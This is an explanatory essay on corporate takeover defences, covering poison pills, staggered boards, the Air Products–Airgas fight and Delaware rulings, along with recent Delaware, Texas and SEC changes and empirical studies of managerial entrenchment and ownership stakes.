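A poison pill gives every shareholder the right to buy new shares at a deep discount if anyone acquires more than a set percentage of the company without the board's consent. The acquirer's rights become void. Airgas' *Form 8-K* (2007), for example, announced one right for each share of Airgas, an American distributor of industrial and medical gases, with a threshold of 15%.

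Suppose a buyer acquires 15% of the company with 100 million shares, and each right lets its holder pay $50 for two new shares. If everyone else uses their rights, they pay in $4.25 billion and receive 170 million shares:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's shares | 15 million | 15 million |
| Other shareholders' shares | 85 million | 255 million |
| Value of the company | $5 billion | $9.25 billion |
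| Value of each share | $50 | $34.26 |
| Buyer's stake | 15% | 5.6% |
| Value of the buyer's shares | $750 million | $514 million |

The buyer loses $236 million, and the other shareholders gain the same amount. Many pills are harsher. If each right let its holder pay $200 for eight shares, the buyer's stake would fall to 1.9% and she would lose $327 million.

Buyers therefore almost never cross the threshold. In one exception, a competitor of the software company Selectica deliberately triggered Selectica's pill in 2008, and its stake fell from 6.7% to 3.3%. The board can cancel the rights at almost no cost, so a buyer has to win over the directors or replace them.

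Directors can adopt a pill in a single meeting without asking shareholders, so even a company without a pill is protected by the one its board could adopt. Scholars call this a shadow pill. Elon Musk announced an offer for Twitter on 14 April 2022, and the board adopted a pill with a 15% threshold the next day. Ten days later it agreed to sell to him at his original offer price, so a board that adopts a pill may still agree to sell.

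### Why a staggered board takes two elections

Since almost any board can adopt a poison pill, a company's protection depends on how quickly an outsider can replace the directors. If they all stand for election every year, a bidder can win one election and have the new board cancel the pill. On a staggered board of nine, only three seats come up each year, so the bidder has to win over shareholders at two annual meetings to gain a majority. It must also keep its money available until the second meeting.

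Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if a bidder could not get around it, for instance by having shareholders dismiss directors early or add new seats. No hostile bidder won an election fight against an effective staggered board. Such a board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61% and reduced shareholder returns at targets of hostile bids by an estimated 8 to 10%.

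Most of these companies had adopted staggered boards before court rulings on takeovers made these boards so powerful, which weakens the argument that shareholders had knowingly accepted this much protection. Harvard Law School's *Study suggests staggered boards hurt shareholders* describes a follow-up in which the same researchers found that the harm persisted even where most directors were independent. Staggered boards also did not seem to help shareholders when a company negotiated its own sale, although defenders often say that they give directors time to bargain for a better price.

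### Air Products' bid for Airgas

Airgas had a poison pill and a staggered board when Air Products, a larger gas company, tried to buy it. A Delaware business combination law, which delays mergers after a hostile purchase, also protected Airgas. Peter McCausland, its founder and chief executive, owned about 9.5% of the shares. Airgas shares closed at $43.53 the day before Air Products announced its public offer.

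| Date | Air Products' offer per share |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | $60 in Air Products shares, made privately |
| December 2009 | $62 in cash and shares, made privately |
| February 2010 | $60 in cash, made publicly to all shareholders |
| July 2010 | $63.50 in cash |
| September 2010 | $65.50 in cash |
| December 2010 | $70 in cash, described as "best and final" |

The Airgas board rejected every offer as too low. In April 2010 it changed the company's bylaws so that it could postpone the annual meeting, which gave it more time to show shareholders improving results. At the September meeting, shareholders elected all three of Air Products' nominees, and McCausland lost his seat. Eight days later the board created a tenth seat and appointed him to it.

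Shareholders had also voted to hold the next annual meeting in January 2011, which would have cut the wait for a second election to four months. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, upheld the change in October. The state's Supreme Court overturned it in November, ruling that annual meetings must be about a year apart. Air Products would now have to wait until late summer 2011, and it said it would not pursue its offer that long.

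The three new directors joined the rest of the board in rejecting the offer, presumably to Air Products' disappointment. They had first questioned Airgas's managers about the company's plans and pressed for advice from a third investment bank, which agreed with the other two that $70 a share was inadequate. One of the new directors, John Clancey, told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill." He later testified that without it, holders of 51% of the shares might sell and leave the other 49% with little choice. The board valued the company at $78 a share or more in a sale.

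### The tests Delaware courts apply

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges decide what their boards may do to resist a takeover bid. Since the 1985 *Unocal* decision, directors have had to show that they investigated properly and had reasonable grounds to see the bid as a threat to the company. Their response must also be proportionate to that threat, so directors cannot use defences that make it impossible for any bidder to succeed or that force shareholders to accept the board's own plan.

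In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, the judge, Chandler (2011), let Airgas's board keep its pill. He found that the directors honestly and reasonably believed the offer price was too low. Under earlier Supreme Court rulings, a low price counts as a threat because shareholders may disbelieve the board and sell by mistake. Chandler doubted that Airgas's shareholders would make this mistake, because they were sophisticated investors and McCausland agreed in court that they had enough information to decide. He personally thought the pill had already served its purpose, but he could not overrule the higher court.

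He denied that a board can "just say no", since it must first justify its defences to a judge. But a board that justifies them can block the bid until the bidder wins a majority of the board's seats. Davis Polk's *Delaware Court Declines to Pull Airgas Poison Pill* reported that Air Products withdrew its offer shortly after the ruling.

Judges have been stricter when a board interferes with an election. In *Blasius* (1988), the directors of Atlas Corporation added two seats and filled them so that a shareholder with about 9% of the shares could not win a majority of the board. The judge accepted that they had acted in good faith but struck down the appointments. He held that a board whose main purpose was to frustrate a vote needed a "compelling justification", which boards could rarely supply.

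In *Coster v. UIP* (2023), Delaware's Supreme Court made the rule part of the *Unocal* test. A board that interferes with a vote must now show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and was not acting to keep itself in office. Its response must be proportionate and must not prevent shareholders from voting freely. The two owners of the property company in the case were deadlocked, and the court allowed the board to break the tie by issuing shares to a long-serving employee. The decision gives directors a better chance of defending an action that affects a vote, provided they had an honest reason for it and were not simply trying to stay in office.

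### What Airgas shareholders later received

In November 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to the French company Air Liquide for $143 a share, more than twice Air Products' final offer. Lipton, Neff and colleagues (2015), partners at the law firm that had defended Airgas, saw the sale as vindicating the board in *The Long-Term Value of the Poison Pill*. They compared keeping one Airgas share from February 2011 with selling it then for $70 and investing the money in the S&P 500. With dividends reinvested, the share would have been worth $156 by November 2015, and the S&P 500 investment $121.

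Much of that advantage came from the premium paid by the second buyer, Air Liquide. Smith (2015) reported in *France's Air Liquide Is Buying Airgas for $13.4 Billion* that it paid over 50% more than Airgas's average share price in the previous month, and 20% more than the previous year's average. If the shareholder had sold at the monthly average and received the same dividends, she would have had about $104 at most, less than the S&P 500 investor. At the yearly average she would have had about $130, slightly more than that investor. Air Liquide's own shares fell by over 6% on the news, which suggests that investors thought it had overpaid.

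Airgas could accept the later bid only because it had stayed independent, so the directors deserve some of the credit. That result and the conduct of Air Products' own nominees make it hard to believe that the directors refused $70 mainly to protect their jobs. But shareholders who would have preferred the money in 2011 had no chance to take it, and one good result is weak evidence about pills in general. Lipton and colleagues, who accept that refusing a bid is not always right, describe one other success in detail, McGraw-Hill's refusal of a bid in 1979.

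### What the defences do to a company's value

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, gave about 1,500 large American companies one point for each of 24 provisions that restrict shareholders' rights or protect managers. In the 1990s, an investor who bought shares in the companies with the lowest scores and bet against those with the highest would have beaten the expected return by 8.5 percentage points a year. Companies with low scores were also more profitable and made fewer acquisitions.

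Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, found that six of the 24 provisions explained these results and the other 18 made no apparent difference. The six, which make up their entrenchment index, are staggered boards, limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws, limits on their power to change the charter, requirements for more than a simple majority to approve a merger, poison pills, and golden parachutes, which are payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Companies with more of these six provisions had lower market values relative to their assets.

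A weakness of both indices is that they give a company a point for having a pill, even though companies without one could adopt it overnight. The link between index scores and share returns also disappeared in the 2000s, possibly because investors had learned to take the defences into account. A company may also adopt defences because its value is already low and its managers fear a bid.

The Airgas dispute provided a way to test whether staggered boards lower company value. The October 2010 ruling on January meetings weakened staggered boards at many Delaware companies, and the November ruling restored their strength. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, in *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, found that the affected companies' shares tended to rise after the October ruling and fall after the November one. This suggests investors thought staggered boards were harmful. However, Amihud and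 Stoyanov (2017), in *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?*, found that the result was not statistically significant in some other samples.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe (*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, 2017) followed companies over several decades as they adopted or abandoned staggered boards. They found no evidence that adopting one lowered a company's value. Value tended to rise after adoption at companies that depended on research or on close relationships with customers, suppliers and employees. The researchers suggest that a protected board can make more credible promises to continue a long project or honour an understanding with a supplier. However, companies choose when to adopt a staggered board, and a board might do so just when it expects a promising project to pay off. The project could then explain the rise in value.

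These findings are compatible if hostile bids are rare. If one company in fifty receives a hostile bid each year, a 9% loss to those companies' shareholders averages less than 0.2% a year across all companies, and modest benefits elsewhere could outweigh it. This estimate omits bids that the defences deterred entirely and any waste by managers who feel safe. Even so, the evidence that staggered boards hurt the shareholders of companies facing a hostile bid is much stronger than the evidence that they lower the average company's value.

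Replying to Bebchuk and colleagues' 2002 study, the takeover lawyer Mark Gordon argued in *Takeover defenses work. Is that such a bad thing?* that nobody should be shocked that defences keep companies independent. That is a fair point, but the study also estimated how much independence cost shareholders.

### Whether managers with more to gain resist less

A chief executive can lose his job in a takeover, but the takeover also raises the value of his shares. Walkling and Long (1984), in *Agency Theory, Managerial Welfare, and Takeover Bid Resistance*, compared tender offers that managers had opposed with offers they had accepted. Managers who stood to gain more money personally were less likely to resist. The size of the premium offered to shareholders did not explain which offers managers opposed, although managers protecting shareholders should have opposed low bids the most.

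McCausland does not fit this pattern. He refused $70 a share, although that price would have made his stake worth about $210 million more than on the day before the public offer. He may have been confident of getting a higher price later or valued running the company he had founded. Walkling and Long's result also complicates the entrenchment index. A golden parachute protects an executive from the financial cost of losing his job, which may make him more willing to accept a takeover.

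### Changes in state law

In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporate law through a bill called SB 21. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) that SB 21 protects directors, officers and controlling shareholders from damages if they follow certain procedures. For most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, this protection now requires approval by only one of two groups, an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders. SB 21 also limits shareholders' demands for company records (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!*, 2026).

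Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the overhaul of the state's business law in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) called the ruling a win for founders, insiders and private equity owners. Minority shareholders lost some of their power to challenge deals in court. Managers with small stakes gained less than controlling shareholders, but they benefit from the limits on shareholders' access to company records, which make misconduct harder to prove. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the changes to fears that companies would leave Delaware.

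Texas has been competing for those companies. A May 2025 law lets listed Texas companies require a stake of up to 3% before a shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of shares. Another 2025 law lets many of them require a shareholder who submits a proposal to own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, and to seek support from the holders of two-thirds of the voting power. Both laws shift power from small shareholders to directors and managers, though neither stops a shareholder from nominating rival directors.

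### Federal changes on shareholder proposals

Under federal Rule 14a-8, shareholders who have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years can have a proposal included in the materials the company sends to voters and put to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are only recommendations, but boards often respond to them. In the early 2010s, investors used such proposals to persuade roughly a hundred large companies to give up their staggered boards.

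For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal could ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, whether they would object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Managers can now exclude a proposal on their own judgement, and a shareholder who objects may have to sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

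*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the number of proposals fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, and that the share of votes that won a majority fell from 14% to about 7%. The SEC's withdrawal can't easily explain the fall in support, since shareholders vote only on the proposals that companies include.

In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has discouraged states from writing their own rules. But no state currently requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*,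 so for now management would mostly decide whether to publish them.

The SEC also wants to let managers use the proxies they collect to vote on more of the proposals that shareholders raise at the meeting itself. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares, but many small shareholders pay little attention to these votes, so managers would probably gain from the change too. The plan was not yet final at the start of December 2026, when McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for investors asking Congress to oppose it.

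## What managers do once they are protected from takeover

Companies with strong takeover defences may differ from other companies in many ways, so comparing the two groups can't show how protection changes a manager's behaviour. In the late 1980s, American states passed laws to make thousands of companies harder to take over. This looked like a better test, because the laws covered many companies whose managers had not asked for protection.

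### Laws written for one company

Thirty states passed business combination laws between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, a buyer who acquires a large stake without the board's prior approval must wait, usually three to five years, before merging with the company or buying its assets. Hostile buyers in the 1980s often borrowed most of the price and counted on the target's assets to repay the debt, so a long delay could make lenders unwilling to finance a bid.

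State antitakeover laws generally cover companies incorporated in the state, wherever their offices and factories are. Earlier laws were broader, and the Supreme Court struck down one from Illinois in 1982. In 1987 it upheld a narrower Indiana law, and many states then passed their own.

A single company was often behind a state's antitakeover law. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports that Greyhound executives practically wrote Arizona's law, which became known as the "Greyhound Bill". Washington State passed its law to help Boeing. After Mesa Petroleum announced plans in July 1987 to buy $15 million of Boeing's shares, the legislature met in a special session and passed a business combination law within two weeks (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*).

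Companies that lobbied for an antitakeover law probably had unusual reasons for wanting protection. For most other companies, the law's passage was unrelated to their own prospects, so if they changed course afterwards, the law is a plausible cause.

### Two plants in New York

Wages and profits also change with the economy, so comparing a company before and after a law isn't enough. Bertrand and Mullainathan illustrate their solution with two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Delaware passed its law in 1988, and California never passed one.

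Suppose hourly wages rise from $10.00 to $10.50 at the California company's plant and from $10.00 to $10.60 at the Delaware company's plant. Both plants face the same local economy, which should account for 50 cents of the increase at each. The other 10 cents is the estimated effect of the Delaware law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Bertrand and Mullainathan applied it to census records of manufacturing plants belonging to about 1,000 companies between 1976 and 1995. For white-collar staff they used a separate census of head offices and other administrative sites. It didn't give the sites' locations, so they could not adjust the white-collar results for local conditions.

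| Outcome | Estimated change after a law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up 1.3% |
| Wages in administrative offices | Up about 4% |
| Number of staff per administrative office | Up roughly 9 to 12% |
| Share of plants closed or sold each year | Down 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 9% |
| Share of plants opened or bought each year | Down 1.9 percentage points, from an average of about 6.5% |
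| Productivity, ranked against the same industry | Down just over one percentile |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Company size | No significant change |

On these figures, a company with 100 plants would normally close or sell nine a year and open or buy six or seven. Under a business combination law, it would close or sell six or seven and open or buy four or five. It would end up about the same size as before, with older plants.

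### Coasting instead of expanding

The companies studied opened fewer plants once a law protected them from takeover, and the fall was as large for plants they built themselves as for plants they bought. Marris's model predicts that they would grow faster, because it assumes that managers want to build empires and that only the fear of takeover restrains them.

Bertrand and Mullainathan think that the average protected manager prefers a quiet life, avoiding hard decisions rather than expanding the firm. They take the phrase from the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. To close a plant, a manager has to lay people off and face their union, and to open one he has to find a good project, learn about a new market and perhaps upset the balance of power among senior managers. Paying higher wages may also help him avoid conflict with his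 workers.

Productivity fell after the laws passed, which suggests that better pay didn't benefit shareholders, as it might have if it had made workers more loyal and more willing to learn skills specific to the company. The decline was largest two or more years after a law passed, so it doesn't look like a temporary cost of retraining.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found only one sign of empire building, the growth in administrative staff. They suggest that studies of acquisitions give a different impression because those studies look only at companies that make acquisitions, whose managers are more likely than most to want to expand.

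Shleifer and Vishny's theory could also explain the fall in new plants. A manager who expands the company to make himself hard to replace has less need to do so once the law protects him. But the theory would not explain why he also closes fewer old plants and lets productivity slip. Those findings fit the quiet life explanation better.

Some of Bertrand and Mullainathan's results are fragile. When they compared only companies in states that eventually passed a law, the rise in production wages was no longer statistically significant. When they allowed large and small plants to follow different trends, the fall in return on capital shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2. The changes in plant openings and closures held up better.

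### Where competition is weak

A manager can enjoy a quiet life only if the company can afford it, and a company that lets its costs rise will lose business to efficient rivals. Giroud and Mueller (2009) tested this in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, using the same thirty laws and almost 11,000 companies.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. An industry with ten equal companies scores 0.1 (ten times 0.1 squared) and one with two equal companies scores 0.5, so a higher score means weaker competition.

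After an antitakeover law passed, the return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points on average, from a typical level of 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the fifth of the sample with the weakest competition and by only 0.1 points in the fifth with the strongest. When newspapers first reported on a law, share prices fell by about 0.5% in less competitive industries and hardly moved in competitive ones.

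Giroud and Mueller also looked for the cause of the lower returns. They found no empire building, since capital spending, asset growth and the number and value of acquisitions did not change. In less competitive industries, though, companies spent more on supplies, overheads and wages. Managers there seem to have haggled less with suppliers, unions and their own departments. The wage evidence is the weakest because few companies reported wages.

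Giroud and Mueller also found that antitakeover laws made takeovers significantly less likely only in competitive industries, where profits barely changed. They suggest that in other industries two effects cancelled out, because the laws made bids more expensive but also let managers become lax, which gave buyers more to gain. This may be right, but there is still no direct evidence that the laws deterred takeovers in the industries where they seemed to do harm.

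### Protected executives live longer

If protected managers have an easier time, they might be healthier. In *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* (2025), Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues traced the births and deaths of chief executives who had run large American companies between 1975 and 1991. To study anti-takeover laws, they used only the 1,605 who had taken the job before their state passed one, because less healthy people might have sought the job once it became safer.

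Each year under a business combination law was associated with a roughly 4% lower death rate among executives. For the average protected executive, this meant roughly two more years of life. Leading a company through an industry-wide slump shortened life by about 1.1 years, close to the effect of smoking until age 30.

Borgschulte and colleagues found no sign that boards paid protected executives less in return for the easier job, so these executives apparently received a valuable private benefit that cost them nothing. The benefit would not appear in any accounts, as a larger company or a corporate jet would.

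Borgschulte and colleagues did not measure how hard the executives worked or how stressed they felt. There is some evidence that protected executives kept their jobs longer, but the researchers doubt that this explains why they lived longer. The result is consistent with the idea that protected managers choose a quiet life, but it depends on the same laws as the other studies.

### Whether the laws protected anyone

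Corporate lawyers have generally dismissed business combination laws as irrelevant, for reasons Catan and Kahan (2014) explain in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*. These laws restrict what a hostile buyer can do after acquiring a large holding, but a poison pill stops the buyer from acquiring one. If a company can adopt a pill overnight, no hostile buyer acquires enough shares for the law to matter. A buyer who replaces the directors can have the new board remove both obstacles. Delaware's courts had approved the pill by 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law.

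Catan and Kahan also argue that the laws are not strong on their own. A buyer who gains control can still raise money to repay the takeover debt by having the company borrow, pay out cash or sell divisions to third parties. The law mainly stops the buyer from forcing out the remaining shareholders through a merger. In Delaware, that restriction does not apply if the offer brings the buyer 85% of the shares. Catan and Kahan found seven hostile bids in which a business combination law or a similar one covered the target but the board could not use a pill. The law did not stop the buyer in any of them.

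Their argument is weaker outside Delaware. In the late 1980s, courts applying the law of New York, New Jersey and several other states ruled against the usual kind of pill or cast doubt on it, until legislatures overrode them. Bertrand and Mullainathan's main results hold without the Delaware companies, so they could come from states where a business combination law did add some protection for a few years. Borgschulte and colleagues add that a law could make managers feel safer even if it stopped no bids, and Boeing and Greyhound evidently thought the laws were worth having.

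Karpoff and Wittry accept part of the legal critique. They point out that until the Supreme Court's 1982 decision, 38 states had earlier antitakeover laws that gave managers very strong defences. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data start in 1976, so for about half of the period before the business combination laws, many of the companies were better protected than they would be later. Most states also passed other antitakeover laws before or alongside their business combination law, which makes it hard to tell which law had an effect.

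In a 2018 paper, Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven outcomes from earlier studies, such as profitability, investment and debt. Without allowing for these complications, they found that business combination laws had a significant effect on all seven. When they allowed for them, only three effects remained. Companies' assets grew more slowly, their overheads were higher and they carried more debt. Slower growth and higher overheads fit the quiet life, but more debt does not, because debt puts managers under pressure and protected managers would be expected to avoid it.

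Karpoff and Wittry concluded that researchers should keep using antitakeover laws but study them more carefully. They thought laws explicitly authorising poison pills might be a better test, since their effects were at least as large.

### How the comparison can go wrong

In *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, Baker (2021) extended the criticism by showing that the usual method can mislead when states pass laws in different years, because companies that are already protected become part of the comparison group for companies that gain protection later.

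Suppose a law lowers companies' return by one percentage point every year after it passes. State A passes the law in 1987 and state B in 1989. In 1990 returns fall by one point in state B because of its new law, but they also fall by one point in state A because of its old one. A researcher who uses A as the benchmark for B will conclude that the law did nothing. If the harm grew faster in state A, the law would seem to help companies in state B.

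Baker first corrected errors in the records of where companies were incorporated, which if anything made the published results look stronger. He then compared companies that had just gained protection only with suitable companies that had not, from five years before each law to five years after. The effects of business combination laws on all seven outcomes were now mostly close to zero. Where they were not, the companies had usually started to diverge before the law passed, so the law could not have been the cause. Only a small increase in debt after states authorised poison pills held up reasonably well.

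Baker also cites a warning about repeatedly using the same laws. Karpoff and Wittry listed 81 papers that used them. If researchers test 100 outcomes that a law does not affect, about five will appear significant at the usual 5% threshold, and those five are the most likely to be published.

Baker studied company accounts and did not retest wages or plant openings and closures, so he did not overturn Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings on plants as he did the others. The bias he describes usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so it does not obviously explain the large effects they found. But Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same laws and a very similar method, so their findings are much less secure than they seemed in 2003. Giroud and Mueller's result is also much less secure, because Baker found no reliable effect on company profitability.

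His results don't show that protected managers work as hard as anyone else. If poison pills had already made these managers safe, the laws gave them no new protection and no reason to change, so studying the laws cannot show whether safe managers coast or expand. The quiet life remains a plausible account of how many of them behave, and the plant records give it some direct support. The laws provide no evidence for empire building, because none of the studies, using either the old methods or the new ones, found that companies grew faster after a law passed.

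## Whether a larger stake makes managers more accountable

A larger stake has two opposing effects on a manager's accountability. It makes him bear more of the cost of any waste, but the votes that usually come with it make him harder to remove if he runs the company badly. A manager who owns enough of the votes doesn't need a law or a poison pill to protect him from a takeover.

### How a manager's votes affect a takeover

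Stulz (1988), in *Managerial control of voting rights*, modelled the second effect. The manager in his model values control and refuses to sell his shares to a hostile buyer, who must therefore get a majority of the votes from the other shareholders. The more shares the manager holds, the larger the fraction of the other shares the buyer needs, and the higher the price the buyer must offer.

Suppose half of the outside shareholders would sell at 30% above the market price, and the other half have minimum prices spread evenly between 30% and 60% above it. A potential buyer appears, and the highest premium it can afford is equally likely to be anything from zero to 80%.

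| Manager's stake | Portion of the outside shares the buyer needs | Premium it must offer | Chance it can afford this | Premium × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 62.5% | 18.8% |
| 25% | 67% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 83% | 50% | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 50% | No majority available | – | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows what the prospect of a takeover is worth to outside shareholders. This value rises at first as the manager's stake grows, because the manager's refusal to sell forces the buyer to pay more. Then it falls, because fewer buyers can afford the price, and at 50% no hostile bid can succeed. Different assumptions would move the peak, but the rise and fall are a general result of Stulz's model.

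In Jensen and Meckling's model, a larger stake raises the company's value because the manager wastes less, but in Stulz's model, a moderate stake raises it even if the manager behaves as before. So if companies are worth more when their managers own more, that alone doesn't show that the managers are doing a better job.

### The first studies of ownership and value

In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988), Morck, Shleifer and Vishny compared 371 of the largest American industrial companies in 1980. They measured performance mainly by Tobin's Q, which they calculated as the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. A high Q may reflect good management, but it may also reflect patents, a famous brand or a monopoly.

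After adjusting for industry, size, debt, and spending on research and advertising, they found that Q changed direction twice as the board's combined stake increased:

| Board's combined stake | Change in Q for each extra percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | Up 0.062 |
| 5 to 25% | Down 0.016 |
| Above 25% | Up 0.008 |

For a company with $1 billion of physical assets, a 5% stake was associated with about $310 million more in market value than a negligible stake. At 25%, the difference disappeared.

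Morck and colleagues suggested that a larger stake improves managers' incentives at every level of ownership, but that between 5% and 25% entrenchment grows faster and its harm outweighs this benefit. Above 25%, they suggested, managers are already so secure that more shares barely protect them further but still improve their incentives. An earlier study had found no successful hostile takeovers of companies whose insiders owned more than 30%.

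They had doubts about this explanation. A stake of 5 to 10% is rarely enough to win a board election, so votes alone could not explain why value began to fall at 5%. They thought large stakes probably came with other protection, such as being the founder, having served for many years or having a board full of insiders. They also thought the initial rise was too large to come from incentives alone, since the average company's Q was only 0.85, and it may partly reflect successful companies paying their managers more in shares.

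The turning points are also uncertain. Morck and colleagues chose 5% and 25% because they fitted the data best among the pairs they tried, and admitted that they had little theoretical reason for the choice. When they used profits instead of Q, only the rise up to 5% remained statistically significant. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) objected that if managers' interests change as their stakes grow, the result should be a smooth curve, not a zigzag.

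McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional evidence on equity ownership and corporate value*, did find a smooth curve relating Q to the stake of directors and officers. They studied 1,173 listed companies in 1976 and 1,093 in 1986, including many smaller ones. Q rose with the stake up to 49.4% in the 1976 sample and 37.6% in the 1986 sample, then fell slightly. This is closer to Stulz's prediction. But insiders at the median company owned only 5 or 6%, so the peaks depend on a small number of companies with unusually large insider stakes.

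The two studies' findings conflict for companies where insiders own between 5% and 25%, a common range. Hermalin and Weisbach found a different set of turning points, at 1%, 5% and 20%, in a smaller sample of chief executives.

### Whether the stake causes the performance

Each of these studies compared different companies at one time, so some other difference between them could explain both the managers' stakes and the companies' values. One of several examples in *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership* (Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia, 1999) is a company whose value lies in research and reputation. Such a company is harder for outsiders to supervise than one that owns warehouses, so its owners may want managers to hold more shares. It will also have a higher Q, because its market price includes the value of the research, which the figure for assets mostly omits. Large stakes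 and high values would then occur together even if the stakes had no effect on value.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Owners who are unusually good at monitoring their managers don't need to give them many shares, and these owners lose less to waste. Small managers' stakes would then be associated with high firm values.

Himmelberg and colleagues followed a random sample of companies, initially 600, from 1982 to 1992. They compared each company with itself over time to remove the influence of traits that stayed the same. They then could no longer conclude that changes in managers' ownership affected performance. They found some evidence of an effect with another method, but considered it tentative.

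The economist Stacey Kole had argued that good performance leads to larger stakes, rather than the other way around. Himmelberg and colleagues reproduced her evidence but thought it more likely that the same underlying traits caused both. Their own test gives strong reason to distrust the turning points. But it is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, because managers' stakes usually change little from one year to the next, and a small change may have an effect too small to detect.

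Later work with much more data reversed the basic finding. In *Why are firms with more managerial ownership worth less?*, Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2021) used more than 50,000 annual observations from 1988 to 2015 and found that Q was generally lower where managers owned more. In their 2018 draft, a company whose managers owned 4% had a Q about 0.08 higher than a similar company whose managers owned 30%, a difference of 4% of the average Q. Among the 500 largest companies, they still found the older pattern, in which value rose until managers owned about a quarter of the shares and then fell.

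One explanation for the relationship between managers' stakes and company value is how easily managers can sell their shares, with little role for incentives or entrenchment. Managers typically own a large part of a company when it first sells shares to the public, and most would like to sell some of their holding to spread their risks. At a successful company, they can sell easily because many investors want the shares. At a struggling company, few people trade the shares, so selling a large block pushes the price down. Years later, the successful companies have high values and small managerial stakes, while the struggling ones have low values and large managerial stakes.

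Evidence from two changes in the stock market supports this account. Reforms in the late 1990s made trading on Nasdaq cheaper, and in 2001 American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. After each change, managers' stakes fell more at companies whose shares had become easier to trade. Larger managerial stakes were associated with lower company value only at companies whose shares had been hard to trade in the past.

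Basu, Paeglis and Toffanin (2020), in *Insider ownership and firm value*, show how much the answer depends on which companies are studied. They collected insiders' holdings by hand for 7,706 company-years in 2004, 2009 and 2014. Using the Fortune 500 list for the end of 2003, they couldn't reproduce Morck and colleagues' result, finding no significant relationship between insiders' stake and firm value below 25% and a negative one above it. Depending on the sample, value could rise as the stake grew, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. There is no reliable evidence that managers serve shareholders best at any particular stake, whether 5% or 40%.

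### Pay in shares and options

While researchers argued about the effects of ownership, boards were increasing managers' stakes through pay. In 1993 Congress stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million a year of a top executive's pay from their taxable profits unless the pay depended on performance. Most stock options met this condition, so the limit encouraged companies to use them. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the option is granted. If the share price rises from $50 to $80, an option to buy at $50 is worth at least $30. If the price falls to $20 instead, the holder loses the option's value but none of his own money.

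Options reward managers for gains without exposing them to the same losses as shareholders. In the mid-2000s, new accounting rules made companies treat options as an expense, and many boards switched to granting shares, often with performance conditions attached. Shares expose managers to losses as well as gains.

Jensen, a leading advocate of this kind of pay, concluded in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) that it could do serious harm. If investors value a company far above what it can earn, its managers can't justify the price by running the business well. Telling investors the truth would lower the price and the managers' own wealth, so they are more likely to make risky acquisitions that promise growth, or to manipulate the accounts. Jensen estimated that Enron was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion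 by trying to defend the extra $40 billion.

Takeovers don't help when a company is overvalued. A buyer can profit by improving a company that is cheap because its managers are bad, but not by paying $70 billion for one worth $30 billion. Jensen thought boards would have to restrain overvalued companies, and that giving managers more shares and options would make the problem worse.

### Votes without a matching stake

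Most executives paid in shares get votes and financial risk in equal proportion, but founders and their families can often arrange to have more votes than risk. One way is a pyramid, a chain of companies like the one the Van Sweringen brothers used to control their railroads. If a family owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, the family controls all three. But it bears about 13 cents of each dollar lost at the third company (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51).

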